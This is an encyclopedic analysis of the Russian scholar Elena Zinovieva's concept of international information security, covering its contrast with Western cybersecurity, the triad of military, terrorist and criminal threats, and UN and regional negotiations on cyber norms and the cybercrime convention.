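# Elena Zinovieva's concept of international information security

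## What "international information security" means and how it differs from cybersecurity

International information security, or IIS (международная информационная безопасность), is the Russian term for protecting states and the international order from hostile uses of information technology. It covers attacks on computers and networks, which Western governments mostly treat as a matter of cybersecurity. It also covers content, including propaganda, false reports and other messages that a government regards as dangerous to its society or to itself. Russian diplomats have promoted the concept at the United Nations since 1998. Elena Zinovieva, a political scientist in Moscow, is one of the academics who have since brought it into the study of international relations.

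Zinovieva teaches at MGIMO, the university of Russia's foreign ministry. In 2023 *Наши авторы*, in the journal *Международные процессы*, listed her as a doctor of political sciences, professor in the department of world politics and chief researcher at the university's Neurolab. *Государственный суверенитет в условиях цифровизации* (2026), a MGIMO dissertation on state sovereignty by Sergei Shitkov, names her as Shitkov's academic adviser. She has worked with Andrey Krutskikh, a diplomat who became the Russian president's special representative for information security in 2014 and from 2017 also directed MGIMO's research centre on the subject. Together they produced the centre's report *International Information Security: Russia's Approaches* (2021). In the interview *International Information Security* (2022), Krutskikh said that the centre "defends the national interests of the Russian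 Federation" and gives expert support to the country's foreign policy. Readers of Zinovieva therefore have to distinguish her own analysis from restatements of the ministry's position.

Her main books are two monographs, *Международная информационная безопасность* (2013) and a 2021 book on bilateral and multilateral cooperation. Dmitry Fatykhov, a doctoral candidate in her department, reviewed the later book in detail and sympathetically in *Теоретические и практические аспекты международной информационной безопасности в текущих условиях* (2024), and describes it as a development of the earlier one. Her other books include *Digital International Relations*, with her MGIMO colleague Andrey Baykov. She also edited *Информационная безопасность* (2021), a collection of conference papers on the effects of the pandemic, and a 2025 book on internet governance.

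### Origin and definition

Zinovieva develops a term that others coined. In September 1998 Igor Ivanov, then Russia's foreign minister, wrote to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan to warn that the spread of information technology could create threats. In December the General Assembly adopted a first resolution based on a Russian draft, as the Moscow think tank PIR Center recounts in *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*. Although Russia drafted the resolution, its title does not use the phrase "international information security" and refers instead to information and telecommunications "in the context of international security".

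Writing around 2011, when she was a lecturer, Zinovieva started from the definition in the Information Security Doctrine that Russia approved in September 2000. The doctrine defines information security as a condition in which the country's national interests in the information sphere are protected. Those interests are a balance between the interests of the individual, society and the state, so somebody has to decide what they are and how to balance them. The definition doesn't mention computers. A presidential decree of April 2021 extends the idea to the international level. It defines IIS, also without mentioning computers, as a state of the global information space that preserves peace, security and stability on the basis of international law and equal partnership.

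Definitions this wide are hard to work with, and Zinovieva narrows them by dividing information security into two components.

The information-technical component concerns networks, software, equipment and frequencies. The threats Zinovieva lists include unauthorised access, break-ins to networks and websites, logic bombs (code that lies dormant until a condition triggers it), viruses, unauthorised use of radio frequencies and radio-electronic attack. She gives most weight to critical information infrastructure, the systems on which vital services depend. She thinks disruption at a nuclear power station or the failure of heating systems in the Russian north could do more damage than conventional weapons. She cites Stuxnet, the malware that struck Iranian nuclear facilities in 2010, as proof that such systems are vulnerable.

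The information-psychological component concerns the effect of information on public opinion and on the stability of society and the state. Zinovieva's example is the five-day war over South Ossetia in August 2008, which in her view showed how much now depends on winning over opinion at home and abroad. She called control of the information space an instrument of "soft power", by which she means the ability to impose one's aims on an opponent by influencing his values, attitudes and perceptions. Her definition is more coercive than that of Joseph Nye, the American political scientist who coined the term to mean the power to attract.

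### The contrast with cybersecurity

By 2016 Zinovieva was using the two components to explain why negotiators end up discussing different things. In *Перспективные тенденции формирования международного режима по обеспечению информационной безопасности* (2016), she writes that Russia insists on the terms "information security" and "information space" because they widen the referent object (the thing to be protected) to include the social and humanitarian side of the information society as well as network equipment and software. The United States insists on "cybersecurity", which in her account means only the security of computer networks.

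UN drafters avoid both terms. Their resolutions refer to "ICTs in the context of international security" or the "malicious use of ICTs", where ICTs are information and communication technologies. Zinovieva calls this a fragile compromise, which the parties reached by setting the disputed words aside. She has since used the neutral vocabulary herself. Zinovieva and Ignatov (2024), a paper on the BRICS group of states, has "ICT security" among its keywords.

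If an intruder plants malware in the control system of a power grid, a Western cybersecurity agency and a Russian information security official will agree that this is a threat, because somebody has tampered with a machine and people may lose light and heat. Now suppose a foreign government runs thousands of false accounts on a social network to persuade voters that their election is a fraud. Nobody has broken into anything, and every server works as its owner intended, so this is not an incident under the narrow definition of cybersecurity. It is one under the Russian definition because the target is public opinion and the stability of the state. If hackers steal a political party's emails and publish them, the theft is a threat under both definitions, but the publication is a threat only under the Russian one, even if every email is genuine.

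The contrast lies more in diplomatic vocabulary than in what governments worry about. Western states also respond to hostile content, but under other names, such as disinformation, foreign interference or "hybrid threats". In the 2021 monograph, according to Fatykhov, Zinovieva discusses the European Union's East StratCom team, which the EU set up to answer Russian messaging. A Western government can therefore regard the false accounts in the example as a serious danger and still deny that they belong in a cybersecurity treaty. Part of the reason is practical. Zinovieva reported around 2011 that the states that prefer the narrow term think the social and psychological side covers so many loosely defined questions that countries could hardly agree on it.

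### States decide what counts as a threat

The 2021 monograph explains the disagreement more theoretically. In Fatykhov's summary, Zinovieva treats cybersecurity and information security as two "securitising discourses". The vocabulary comes from the Copenhagen School of security studies, whose members argue that an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority presents it as a grave threat and an audience accepts the claim. For Zinovieva, it is states that determine which information threats exist, what kind they are and how to counter them.

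If she is right, Russia and the United States disagree because they have defined different dangers, and this difference hinders cooperation. Better expertise will not end the dispute, because neither side has made a factual error that an expert could correct. Self-interest also plays a part. Fatykhov adds that the United States probably spoke only of cybersecurity to keep itself free to conduct psychological operations abroad.

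This reflects Zinovieva's criticism of technological determinism, the thesis that technologies by themselves drive the development of society. She grants that control over key technologies brings political influence, but in her view technologies serve people and develop along a path set by political interests. She also holds that the growth of ICTs does not remove the anarchy and conflict of the international system.

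Around 2011 Zinovieva accepted much of the journalist Thomas Friedman's argument that the internet had made the world "flat", but objected that states were responding to the globalisation of information by dividing the information sphere into segments. In the 2016 article she discussed the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig's warning that software functions as law in cyberspace and might come to replace legislation in governing social relations. She thought this somewhat exaggerated, but agreed that every technical decision has political consequences, since it advances some interests and strengthens some groups over others. She concludes that states have a legitimate stake in how engineers and companies run the internet.

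If states create threats by naming them, as in securitisation theory, then the Russian list of threats is no more objective than the American one. Yet Zinovieva's monograph ends with recommendations for Russian foreign policy, and in her articles she generally treats the broad definition as the one that fits the facts. She needs a separate argument for preferring that definition, because securitisation theory does not provide one.

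### The censorship objection

The main Western complaint is that treating content as a security threat allows censorship to be treated as a security measure. Zinovieva herself reported this complaint in 2016, writing that for a long time the United States and the EU would not discuss Russia's proposed rules of conduct because they saw them as an attempt to limit freedom on the internet and introduce censorship.

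Russia's 2011 draft of a UN convention on international information security would let each state set sovereign norms for its information space and govern it by national law. States would have to protect freedom of speech online and could not restrict citizens' access to the information space, except "to protect national and public security". Zinovieva calls this exception important. The draft leaves each government to judge when it applies. If states also define what threatens them, as she argues in the 2021 monograph, nobody else can enforce a limit on the exception.

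Later Russian texts have not closed the gap. The 2023 version lists among the main threats the spread of information that harms the political, social, economic, spiritual, moral and cultural foundations of states. Almost any serious political criticism could fall under one of those words. The same worry came up in the talks on the UN's 2024 cybercrime convention, where Russia wanted to include offences such as incitement to subversive activities. According to PIR Center, Western negotiators and non-governmental organisations answered that such terms had no agreed definition and that authoritarian governments could use them to crack down on dissent online. The negotiators left the provisions out. PIR Center is a Russian institution and broadly favourable to Moscow's aims, so it has little motive to exaggerate the objection.

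*Wojna w sieci* (Legucka 2021), a bulletin of the Polish Institute of International Affairs, gives an outside view of the thinking behind such clauses. It says that Russia stresses the political and social character of a global confrontation over information, and regards the struggle in cyberspace as part of an information war that Western states are waging against it. Western debate, by contrast, centres on the safety of personal data and protection from cyberattacks. A government that believes it is the target of an information war can easily come to see critical foreign broadcasters as combatants and domestic critics as their helpers.

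Some of Zinovieva's own writing supports the critics. In 2016 she recommended that Russia build regional information security arrangements with its neighbours. She said one advantage would be to remove the threat of "colour revolutions" inspired through social networks and new media. Colour revolutions are the mass protests that brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005. Here she applies the concept to protecting sitting governments from their own citizens, on the assumption that foreigners have stirred them up.

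Zinovieva's work contains two replies. The first, in Fatykhov's account of the 2021 book, is that the events around the 2016 US presidential election convinced American officials that they too needed a broader understanding of information security, which they wrote into the National Security Strategy. US intelligence agencies held Russia responsible for a campaign to influence that election; Fatykhov writes of interference that "allegedly" took place. Whoever was behind it, the US reaction supports Zinovieva on one point, because a democratic government faced with a foreign campaign on social media also decided that content could be a matter of national security.

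But it does not answer the objection, which is about the remedy. A state can treat foreign manipulation as a threat and respond by exposing it, sanctioning those who ran it or making platforms disclose who pays for advertisements, all without a power to suppress speech in the name of public security. Zinovieva's doctoral student Shitkov cites both Germany's 2017 law on social networks and Russia's laws on "fakes" as examples of states asserting control over digital space. The comparison obscures how much the laws differ. The German law obliged large platforms to remove content that the criminal code already prohibited, while the Russian law of March 2022 created a new crime, spreading false information about the armed forces, with prison terms of up to fifteen years.

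The other reply, which Zinovieva takes from Oleg Demidov, a researcher at PIR Center, is that the Russian and Western approaches need not contradict each other. Demidov was comparing Russia's wish for a binding treaty with the Tallinn Manual, a 2013 study in which experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre set out how existing international law applies to conflict in cyberspace. He argues that Russia and its allies want to rule such conflicts out, while the manual does not have that purpose, so a state could in principle accept both. This is a fair point about the law of cyber conflict, but it has little bearing on content, since the Tallinn experts were concerned mainly with the technological side. Zinovieva expected the approaches to converge only in the distant future, because the main parties did not trust one another.

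### Digital sovereignty and a change of position

Her own usage has shifted over the years. Around 2011 she wrote that "cybersecurity" should be seen in the context of a triad of military, terrorist and criminal threats. One paragraph later she wrote almost the same sentence with "information security" in its place. She explained the diplomatic difference between the terms towards the end of the same article, but did not yet follow it in her own writing.

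Her judgement of states that restrict information changed more. In that early article she named China, Myanmar and Pakistan as "authoritarian states" that limit the flow of information, and she criticised Yahoo and Google for helping them by blocking sites and handing over users' confidential data. She also wrote that information technology contributes to democratisation and so may make conflict less likely, but that it gives terrorists and criminals new opportunities. About a decade later, in *Кибердипломатия в условиях обострения великодержавной конкуренции*, an article finished in 2022, Zinovieva (2024) judges that the vision of a global internet without state borders has failed. Describing an American-led declaration on the future of the internet, she calls the governments that block foreign platforms "so-called authoritarian states".

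What she now defends is digital sovereignty, a state's claim to govern the networks, data and technology within its borders and to avoid dependence on others for them. The fullest statement is an essay that Zinovieva and Bai Yajie, a postgraduate at MGIMO, wrote for the Russian International Affairs Council after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They give the idea several parts:

- control over the digital infrastructure's links with the outside world, as protection against both cyberattacks and "information influence";
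- an autonomous base of software and hardware, down to routers, chips and semiconductors;
- a national IT industry with its own platforms, search engines and email services;
- recognition in international documents that states are sovereign equals in the digital sphere.

The first item includes both components of information security, and the essay states explicitly that in Russia and China sovereignty includes control over the content of the national segment of the internet. The essay traces the policy's spread to the Arab Spring of 2011, which it says showed how vulnerable political regimes were to outside information. China, formerly an example of restriction, is now the pioneer. The essay attributes the growth of China's independent IT sector to government support and limits on Western technology companies.

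They write that digital sovereignty entails "manageable openness", a willingness to cooperate while staying independent, rather than restricted access. Zinovieva makes a similar case in the article on cyber-diplomacy, where she quotes a Russian foreign ministry official alongside Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, who said that European digital sovereignty did not imply protectionism or self-isolation. The parallel with Europe is real but limited. Zinovieva reported in 2016 that EU countries did not support the idea of digital sovereignty, and by 2020 Germany had made it a priority of its presidency of the EU Council. But European governments have used the phrase mostly for data protection and for independence from American and Chinese suppliers. Shitkov concedes that the concept remains highly contested, surely in part because the term can describe both a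 cloud-computing project and a national firewall.

The denial is hardest to reconcile with the essay's own account of 2022, when Russia banned a number of Western social networks and media outlets. Zinovieva and Bai describe the ban on Western platforms as "another step towards the national digital sovereignty". The ban left Russian users with less access than before, however open the state remained in its dealings with other governments.

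## Military, terrorist and criminal threats

Zinovieva sorts threats to international information security by who is behind them and what they want. States use information technology for military and political ends, terrorist groups for terrorism, and criminals for gain. Russian specialists call this the triad of threats. In *Вызовы и риски глобального информационного общества* (2015) she explains that the actors' aims define the three parts, so the same technique can fall under any of them. For example, encrypting a hospital's records is a crime if the attacker wants a ransom, terrorism if he wants to frighten the public into political concessions, and a military-political act if he works for a government that wants to weaken an enemy.

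### The triad as official doctrine

The triad is Russian state doctrine, and Russia's partners have also agreed to it. In 2009 the six members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a regional body led by China and Russia, signed an agreement on international information security that lists six main threats. The first is information weapons and information war, followed by information terrorism and information crime. Russia's 2011 draft *Convention on International Information Security* has the same structure, with consecutive chapters on military conflict, terrorist use and illegal activity.

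Zinovieva quotes the state policy on IIS that Russia adopted in 2013, which names the use of information technology as a weapon for "military-political, terrorist and criminal purposes". The April 2021 decree updated this policy and gave the military part more prominence. According to *Online Warfare* (2021), the English edition of Legucka's bulletin, Russia now says that activities in cyberspace could lead to conflict between states.

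The official lists include more threats than the triad. The SCO governments also count the abuse of technological dominance, natural and man-made failures, and harmful content, which they describe almost as broadly as Russia's 2023 draft convention does. Such content can come from a private person with no military, terrorist or criminal aim.

According to Fatykhov's summary of her 2021 monograph, Zinovieva names states, terrorist organisations and criminal groups as the sources of threats, but says that companies, online communities and individuals are becoming more important. Some information weapons are cheap and fairly easy to use, which puts them within reach of small states and private groups.

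Zinovieva also traces the diplomatic dispute to the military-political threat. In her 2016 article, she writes that the United States was long willing to discuss terrorism and crime but wanted international documents to leave this threat out, until it changed its position under President Obama. In her summary, the Pentagon's 2015 cyber strategy lists Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as threats, followed by Islamic State and cybercriminals. The United States had thus come to recognize the same three kinds of actor (states, terrorists and criminals), but it still disagreed with Russia about whether a treaty should restrict what states do.

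### Information weapons and war between states

Military-political threats come from governments and their dedicated units. Around 2011 Zinovieva named US Cyber Command and Britain's Cyber Operations Group, which she said wage open and covert information wars as well as defending their own networks. By 2015 she was writing, without giving a source, that more than 120 countries were developing information weapons or cyberweapons. She thinks such weapons appeal to states that cannot keep up in conventional arms. Her example is China, which she says declared in 2001 that it could not match American technology and would rely on information weapons instead.

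Zinovieva quotes the SCO agreement, which defines an information weapon as the information technologies, means and methods used to wage information war. The agreement defines information war as a confrontation between two or more states in the information space. Its aims may include damaging information systems and critical structures, undermining a political or economic system, destabilising a society by mass psychological pressure, and forcing a government to take decisions that suit its opponent. In an annex, the signatories call information weapons the main threat in the field.

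Under this definition, something becomes a weapon only when somebody uses it as one, so a virus, a television broadcast or a social network can qualify. That makes a ban hard to verify, since inspectors could not count such weapons as they count missiles. The definition also fits badly with the rest of the triad. If only states wage information war, a terrorist group cannot possess an information weapon, yet the 2013 policy refers to terrorists and criminals having such weapons, as did Zinovieva around 2011. Her own 2015 definition avoids the problem because it refers to the damage the user intends and does not require the user to be a state.

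Zinovieva uses the 2008 war over South Ossetia to illustrate the struggle for public opinion, though hackers also knocked Georgian government websites offline. In 2015 she added Flame and Red October, two programs that analysts had cited as successful uses of information weapons. Both were spying tools. If they count as weapons, so does much of ordinary electronic espionage, which nearly every capable state conducts.

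Stuxnet is Zinovieva's strongest example, because it did physical damage. Fatykhov's review gives its target as the control system of the Bushehr nuclear power station, which is almost certainly a mistake. Investigators concluded that the malware targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it altered the speed of the centrifuges until they failed. The confusion may have arisen because Iranian officials reported infected staff computers at Bushehr in 2010 and early speculation centred on that site. Zinovieva's own articles refer only to "nuclear facilities" in Iran, which is correct.

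The review adds that the attackers, reportedly Israeli agents, brought Stuxnet in on an infected USB drive. Stuxnet, the best-known attack on critical infrastructure, therefore did not fit Zinovieva's prediction, made around 2011, that such attacks would come through open networks such as the internet.

Zinovieva worries most that a digital dispute between great powers will turn into an armed one. In her section of *«Цифра» и искусственный интеллект на службе дипломатии* (2023), a report she also edited, she describes this as the main military threat. Around 2011 she reported a Russian military theorist's forecast that the next generation of wars would be information wars, but she expected conventional force to keep its role for the foreseeable future, and the war in Ukraine has borne her out.

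### Whether interdependence protects critical infrastructure

Around 2011 Zinovieva wrote that one could name only a small number of attacks on critical information infrastructure, and she offered a reason. These systems connect across borders, and some, such as international finance, are international by nature. States therefore have little interest in disrupting networks on which they themselves depend. (Earlier in the same article she had called attacks on banking and e-government systems widespread, so she presumably meant that serious attacks by states were few.)

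Later events count against the claim in its general form. In December 2015 hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine. On the morning of the full-scale invasion in February 2022, an attack on the satellite operator Viasat disabled modems across Ukraine. In December 2023 another attack shut down Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, for days. Western governments have blamed the Russian state for the first two attacks, and Ukraine has blamed it for all three. Russia denies such accusations.

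NotPetya is the hardest case for her argument. In 2017 attackers broke into the servers of M.E.Doc, a small Ukrainian software company, and used its updates to distribute destructive malware. UN News' *Global rise of cyberattacks exposes limits of technical solutions* (2026) notes the cost to businesses around the world, which the White House put at about $10 billion. The victims included the Russian oil company Rosneft. If the American and British governments are right that Russian military intelligence was responsible, interdependence spread the damage to the attacker's own country but did not deter the attack. The Viasat attack also spread, cutting remote access to thousands of wind turbines in Germany.

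The claim may still hold for systems on which the attacker also relies. Russia does not rely on Ukraine's power grid or telephone network, so it has little reason to spare them in wartime. No state has tried to bring down the international payments system, in which nearly all states have a stake. Interdependence may explain that restraint, but so may fear of retaliation or the technical difficulty of such an attack.

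Zinovieva seems to have lost confidence in this argument. Her 2015 article repeats the passage about Stuxnet almost word for word but drops the explanation based on interdependence, and in 2016 she mentioned American reports of numerous Chinese attacks on US critical infrastructure. She has kept a more practical point, that private companies own much of this infrastructure, including, as Fatykhov reports from the 2021 book, undersea fibre-optic cables. Governments cannot protect it without help from the owners and from the other states through whose waters the cables run.

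Fatykhov also bases his main objection to the book on the cables. Zinovieva distinguishes information infrastructure from traditional infrastructure, and information weapons from conventional ones, but Fatykhov doubts that either distinction still holds. Drones and networked command systems combine the two kinds of weapon, and an ordinary explosive can destroy an information system. He points to the sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, in the same waters as the Russian cables that carry internet traffic to Kaliningrad. Protecting every cable against such a covert attack would be impossibly expensive. He agrees with Zinovieva that large-scale attacks are unlikely, but thinks a few well-placed ones could cause serious disruption.

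The objection is sound, though she had already raised part of it in earlier work. Around 2011 she noted that precision weapons have an information component, and in 2015 she cited the Swiss-based scholar Myriam Dunn's point that the means of attack may be physical or virtual. The difficulty is greater for the treaty that Russia wants, because negotiators banning information weapons would have to decide whether a guided missile is one and whether the ban covers a diver blowing up an undersea cable.

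### Terrorist use

Zinovieva treats terrorist groups mainly as users of communications, who spread propaganda and news of their attacks, recruit, plan operations and coordinate cells that have no central command. She also mentions attacks on information systems. According to Fatykhov, her main case in the 2021 book is Islamic State. It is a much better example of the use of communications, since it became known online for its videos and recruitment rather than for attacks on systems such as power stations. In the 2023 report she again stresses recruitment and ideology, and adds that terrorists and criminals both use the hidden part of the internet to reach black markets for drugs and weapons.

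The harm is therefore largely psychological. The SCO governments describe it as fear and panic in society, alongside damage to information resources that leads to public disorder. But they define information terrorism as the use of information resources "for terrorist purposes", without saying what those purposes are. The 2011 draft convention also leaves them undefined, and groups them with others in the phrase "terrorist, extremist, or other criminal purposes". It would also have states work towards a uniform approach to disabling terrorist websites, but governments that disagree about who is a terrorist are unlikely to agree on which sites to disable.

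### Crime and the $9 trillion figure

The SCO agreement covers two kinds of information crime. Some offences target computers, such as intrusion, viruses and attacks that overload a server. Others are traditional crimes committed with digital tools, including fraud, theft, extortion and the drug trade. Zinovieva's examples in the 2023 report are mostly of the second kind, such as hidden markets and swindlers who steal personal data.

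That report contains her clearest ranking of the threats. She considers military-political use the greatest danger to peace and criminal use the greatest danger to the world economy. She calls terrorist use serious as well, but doesn't rank it in either respect. Like the SCO agreement, she puts the military threat first. Her economic ranking relies on an estimate, which she attributes to UN statistics, that cybercrime may cost the world $9 trillion by 2025.

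She cites a January 2023 UN News item, which is not a statistical source. TASS's *Cybercrime's harm to world economy to soar to $9 trillion 2025* reports that Oleg Syromolotov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, had already given the figure to a UN crime commission in Vienna in May 2022, while arguing for the cybercrime treaty Russia had proposed. He named no source, and it is unclear who first calculated the number or how.

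The history of a similar estimate is better documented. UN News (2025) put the cost of cybercrime at $10.5 trillion a year and credited "industry experts". The figure comes from Cybersecurity Ventures, an American market research firm. According to the firm's *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026), it compounded the figure upward from $3 trillion in 2015 and $6 trillion in 2021. The last step amounts to assuming growth of 15 per cent a year. In the blog post *Say $6 Trillion Again ... I DARE you* (2021), the American cybercrime researcher Gary Warner traces the $3 trillion starting point to a single Microsoft blog post of January 2016. He prefers the method of the security researcher Ross Anderson and colleagues, whose paper *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) estimates the cost of each type of crime separately.

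Recorded losses are far smaller. In the United States they passed $16 billion in 2024, according to an FBI report cited in Gulf News' *A global treaty for a digital age*. Russia's interior ministry counted 81 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, in the first five months of 2025, according to Interfax's *Damage from cybercrime up 20% to exceed 80 bln rubles in Russia* (2025). Many victims never go to the police, and these totals exclude indirect costs such as lost work. Even so, if the United States suffered only a quarter of the world's losses, actual global losses would have to be about 140 times recorded losses to reach $9 trillion.

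The figure Zinovieva cites is best treated as a slogan, and it does not establish that crime does more economic damage than states do. She may still be right, since fraud goes on every day and destructive state attacks are rare. But NotPetya alone cost more than half of the losses the FBI recorded for a year of American cybercrime.

### Cover and accident

Zinovieva observed around 2011 that information crime and terrorism often serve as cover for the interests and aggressive policies of states. This makes the triad harder to apply, because it classifies an attack by the attacker's aim, which a cover is meant to hide. NotPetya looked like ordinary ransomware and demanded payment, but victims who paid could not recover their files. Anyone who believed the demand would have classified a military attack as a crime.

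The 2011 convention lists the difficulty of identifying an attacker as a factor that aggravates every other threat, and mentions groups that act on behalf of others. It allows a state to defend itself only if it can reliably locate the source of the aggression. Zinovieva cites the American analyst Martin Libicki's argument that deterrence works poorly in this field, partly because the victim may not know whom to threaten. In 2015 she mentioned the Russian experts' view that the most complex malware needs a skilled team with time and money. Such complexity is indirect evidence that narrows the list of suspects, but it doesn't show who gave the order, and it doesn't help with simple attacks that a government has hired criminals to carry out.

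She also observes that many threats, such as system failures and human error, involve no hostile intention. The SCO governments have a related category for natural disasters and man-made catastrophes, but none of the eleven threats in the 2011 draft convention is accidental. The omission is understandable in a treaty about hostile acts, though accidents can do as much damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company identified its error within hours. If it had taken days, or if the failure had come during a military crisis, the affected governments might have had to decide how to respond before they knew whether anyone had attacked them.

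## Multilateral and bilateral cooperation between states

Zinovieva thinks states can reduce such dangers only by agreeing on rules, and she has spent much of her career studying why they have agreed on so few. She has used two theories to explain this, and draws different advice for Russia from each.

### Regimes and norms

Zinovieva's 2016 article relies on the theory of international regimes. The standard definition, by the American political scientist Stephen Krasner, describes a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge in one area. Oran Young, another American scholar, divided how regimes form into three stages: governments settle the agenda, negotiate, and carry out what they have agreed. Zinovieva placed information security at the agenda-setting stage worldwide, but she thought some regional groups and pairs of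 states were already carrying out agreements.

In her account, the main obstacle was American power, because the United States led in information technology and did not want to limit its own military use of it. She cites the Russian analyst A. V. Bedritsky's list of American interests, which includes freedom to develop, test and use cyber weapons and a right to retaliate against attacks or pre-empt them. She also suggests that a leading state may prefer many overlapping agreements to one general regime because it can then pick whichever rules suit it at the time, a practice scholars call forum shopping.

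Zinovieva expected cooperation to become more likely if China challenged the American lead, or if a severe crisis showed the major powers how vulnerable they were. China has since become a far stronger rival, and NotPetya spread around the world less than a year after the article appeared. Neither has led to a treaty on state conduct. She could reply that no attack has yet been severe enough, but the theory includes no threshold for severity.

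Zinovieva concluded that the regime would develop most like the nuclear non-proliferation regime. In a 2014 article she had used cooperation in outer space as a model. She barely developed the nuclear comparison, and some of her own observations count against it: information weapons are fairly easy to obtain, victims struggle to identify an attacker, and attack is more effective than defence. The 1968 non-proliferation treaty also let five states keep their nuclear weapons, whereas Russia officially wants a complete ban on information weapons.

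In her article on cyber-diplomacy, finished in 2022, Zinovieva uses the "life cycle of norms", a model that the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink proposed in 1998. In this model, a norm emerges when determined advocates promote it, then spreads rapidly from state to state, until governments take it for granted. Zinovieva places the norms for cyberspace at the first stage. She argues that UN reports already contain the basic norms, but that states disagree about how to apply them and have no legal obligation to do so. She recommends moving gradually from norms to law, ending in a binding UN convention on international information security of the kind that Russia first proposed in 2011.

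Finnemore and Sikkink's theory does not require a convention. They wrote that formal rules help a norm to spread but are not necessary, and that norms rarely spread quickly until about a third of states have adopted them. Zinovieva applies a similar threshold when she dismisses the American-led declaration on the future of the internet because fewer than a third of UN members support it. By that measure the UN's voluntary norms are well past the emergence stage, since the whole General Assembly has endorsed them. But states break them, and a treaty would help only if somebody could detect and penalize the breaches.

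### From the 1998 initiative to a permanent UN body

Russia first asked the United States for a bilateral agreement against the militarisation of the information space. Washington declined, as Zinovieva recounts in an essay for the Russian International Affairs Council, and Russia took the subject to the UN General Assembly in the same year. The UN later convened six Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), each with 15 to 25 states, and four of the groups agreed on a final report. The 2015 report was the most influential. It set out eleven voluntary norms, including one against damaging another state's critical infrastructure, and the General Assembly called on all members to follow the report.

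The next GGE ended in 2017 without a report. Russia then proposed an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) that any member state could join. The General Assembly created it in December 2018 by adopting Resolution 73/27, with 119 votes in favor, 46 against and 14 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications*, 2018). The United States obtained a separate resolution for another GGE, and the two groups worked in parallel until 2021.

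General Assembly resolution 73/27 lists thirteen norms. Zinovieva gives that number in the essay but eleven in the article on cyber-diplomacy, probably because she confused the resolution with the 2015 experts' report, which has eleven. The article also cites sovereign equality and non-intervention as examples of the norms, but the 2015 experts had treated these separately, as principles of international law. This difference matters to her argument for a convention because states already have a legal duty to respect those principles under the UN Charter, while the resolution describes the norms as "voluntary and non-binding".

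In 2020 France and Egypt proposed a Programme of Action, a permanent UN body that would help states put the agreed norms into practice. (Zinovieva dates the proposal to 2018 in one passage and to 2020 in another.) The United States backed it in 2022, and the General Assembly approved both the programme and a Russian resolution in support of the OEWG. In her article, Zinovieva treats the programme as one of several attempts to spread Western values. She is more favourable in her essay, where she says that much of the French text matched Russia's position, including the leading role of the UN and the possibility of new binding norms. The dispute was over the outcome of the talks, as Russia wanted a convention and Western states wanted the norms to stay voluntary.

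The two sides settled the institutional question in July 2025, when the second OEWG adopted its final report by consensus. The General Assembly had set up the group at the end of 2020, and it held eleven sessions, by IISD's count. Its report contained the terms for a permanent Global Mechanism on ICT security (*Regular Institutional Dialogue*, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, 2026). All the earlier groups had been temporary (German Council on Foreign Relations, DGAP, 2025). The new body's full name combines the title of Russia's resolutions with wording from the French programme. The mechanism held its first substantive meeting in New York on 20–24 July 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

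Zinovieva had written that "no reconciling is to be expected". This was too pessimistic about the institution, since France got its permanent body and Russia got a single forum open to every UN member. But she was right about the substance, as Russia still has no convention on state conduct. Some observers thought the compromise conceded too much. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) is subtitled "Consensus at what cost?" Russia's priorities have not changed. Kommersant, reporting on the July meeting, wrote that the authorities see the greatest danger in the use of ICTs to undermine sovereignty, violate territorial integrity and interfere in internal affairs.

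### The cybercrime convention

Russia has had more success with cybercrime negotiations. It sent the UN a draft convention in 2017, and two years later the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to open negotiations. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, attributes this to Russian persistence and the lack of a convincing Western alternative. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. More than sixty states, including Russia, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The European Union also signed, but the United States did not. The convention enters into force after forty ratifications.

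In TASS's *West uses cybercrime as tool of hybrid war against Russia* (2025), Zinovieva called Russia an "intellectual leader" in the field. She complained that Western states had cut many crimes from the Russian draft so they could keep using cybercrime as a weapon. This is hard to believe, because the convention still covers hacking and fraud. A government that wanted to shelter its hackers would have fought those provisions, but much of the Western criticism concerned speech and content offences.

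Zinovieva expects additional protocols to restore some of the crimes left out of the convention, and Russia is working towards that. In August 2026 its UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told a Security Council briefing that a protocol was necessary to prevent terrorist use of new technologies, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, warns that a UN meeting in January will consider whether to negotiate a protocol, and regards it as an opening for Russia's "information control agenda". Adoption is not close, since the convention must have sixty parties before they can consider it.

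### Regional formats

In 2016, Zinovieva advised Russia to build regional information security regimes because she saw the global talks as stuck. She suggested starting with the Collective Security Treaty Organisation (CSTO), Russia's military alliance with several former Soviet states, and possibly extending the arrangement through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO). This would give Russia more control over the rules in its neighbourhood and, she argued, remove the threat of "colour revolutions".

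Events in Armenia, a CSTO member, suggest that shared rules on information do not always prevent protests or keep an alliance together. Mass protests, which the organisers spread through social media and live video, brought down the Armenian government in 2018. The new government froze Armenia's participation in the CSTO in 2024, mainly because the alliance had not helped it against Azerbaijan.

The SCO has made the most legal progress. According to Fatykhov's review of the 2021 monograph, its 2009 agreement was the first international treaty on information security that the parties both signed and ratified. Its members also sent proposed codes of conduct to the UN in 2011 and 2015. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has agreed only on voluntary confidence-building measures, such as exchanging emergency contact points. But its members include Russia, Ukraine and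 the United States, so it brings together the states most likely to misread one another. Zinovieva notes that the OSCE's work on information security declined after 2016. Fatykhov blames the organisation for becoming an instrument of pressure on Russia, and writes that Russia has in effect stopped taking part.

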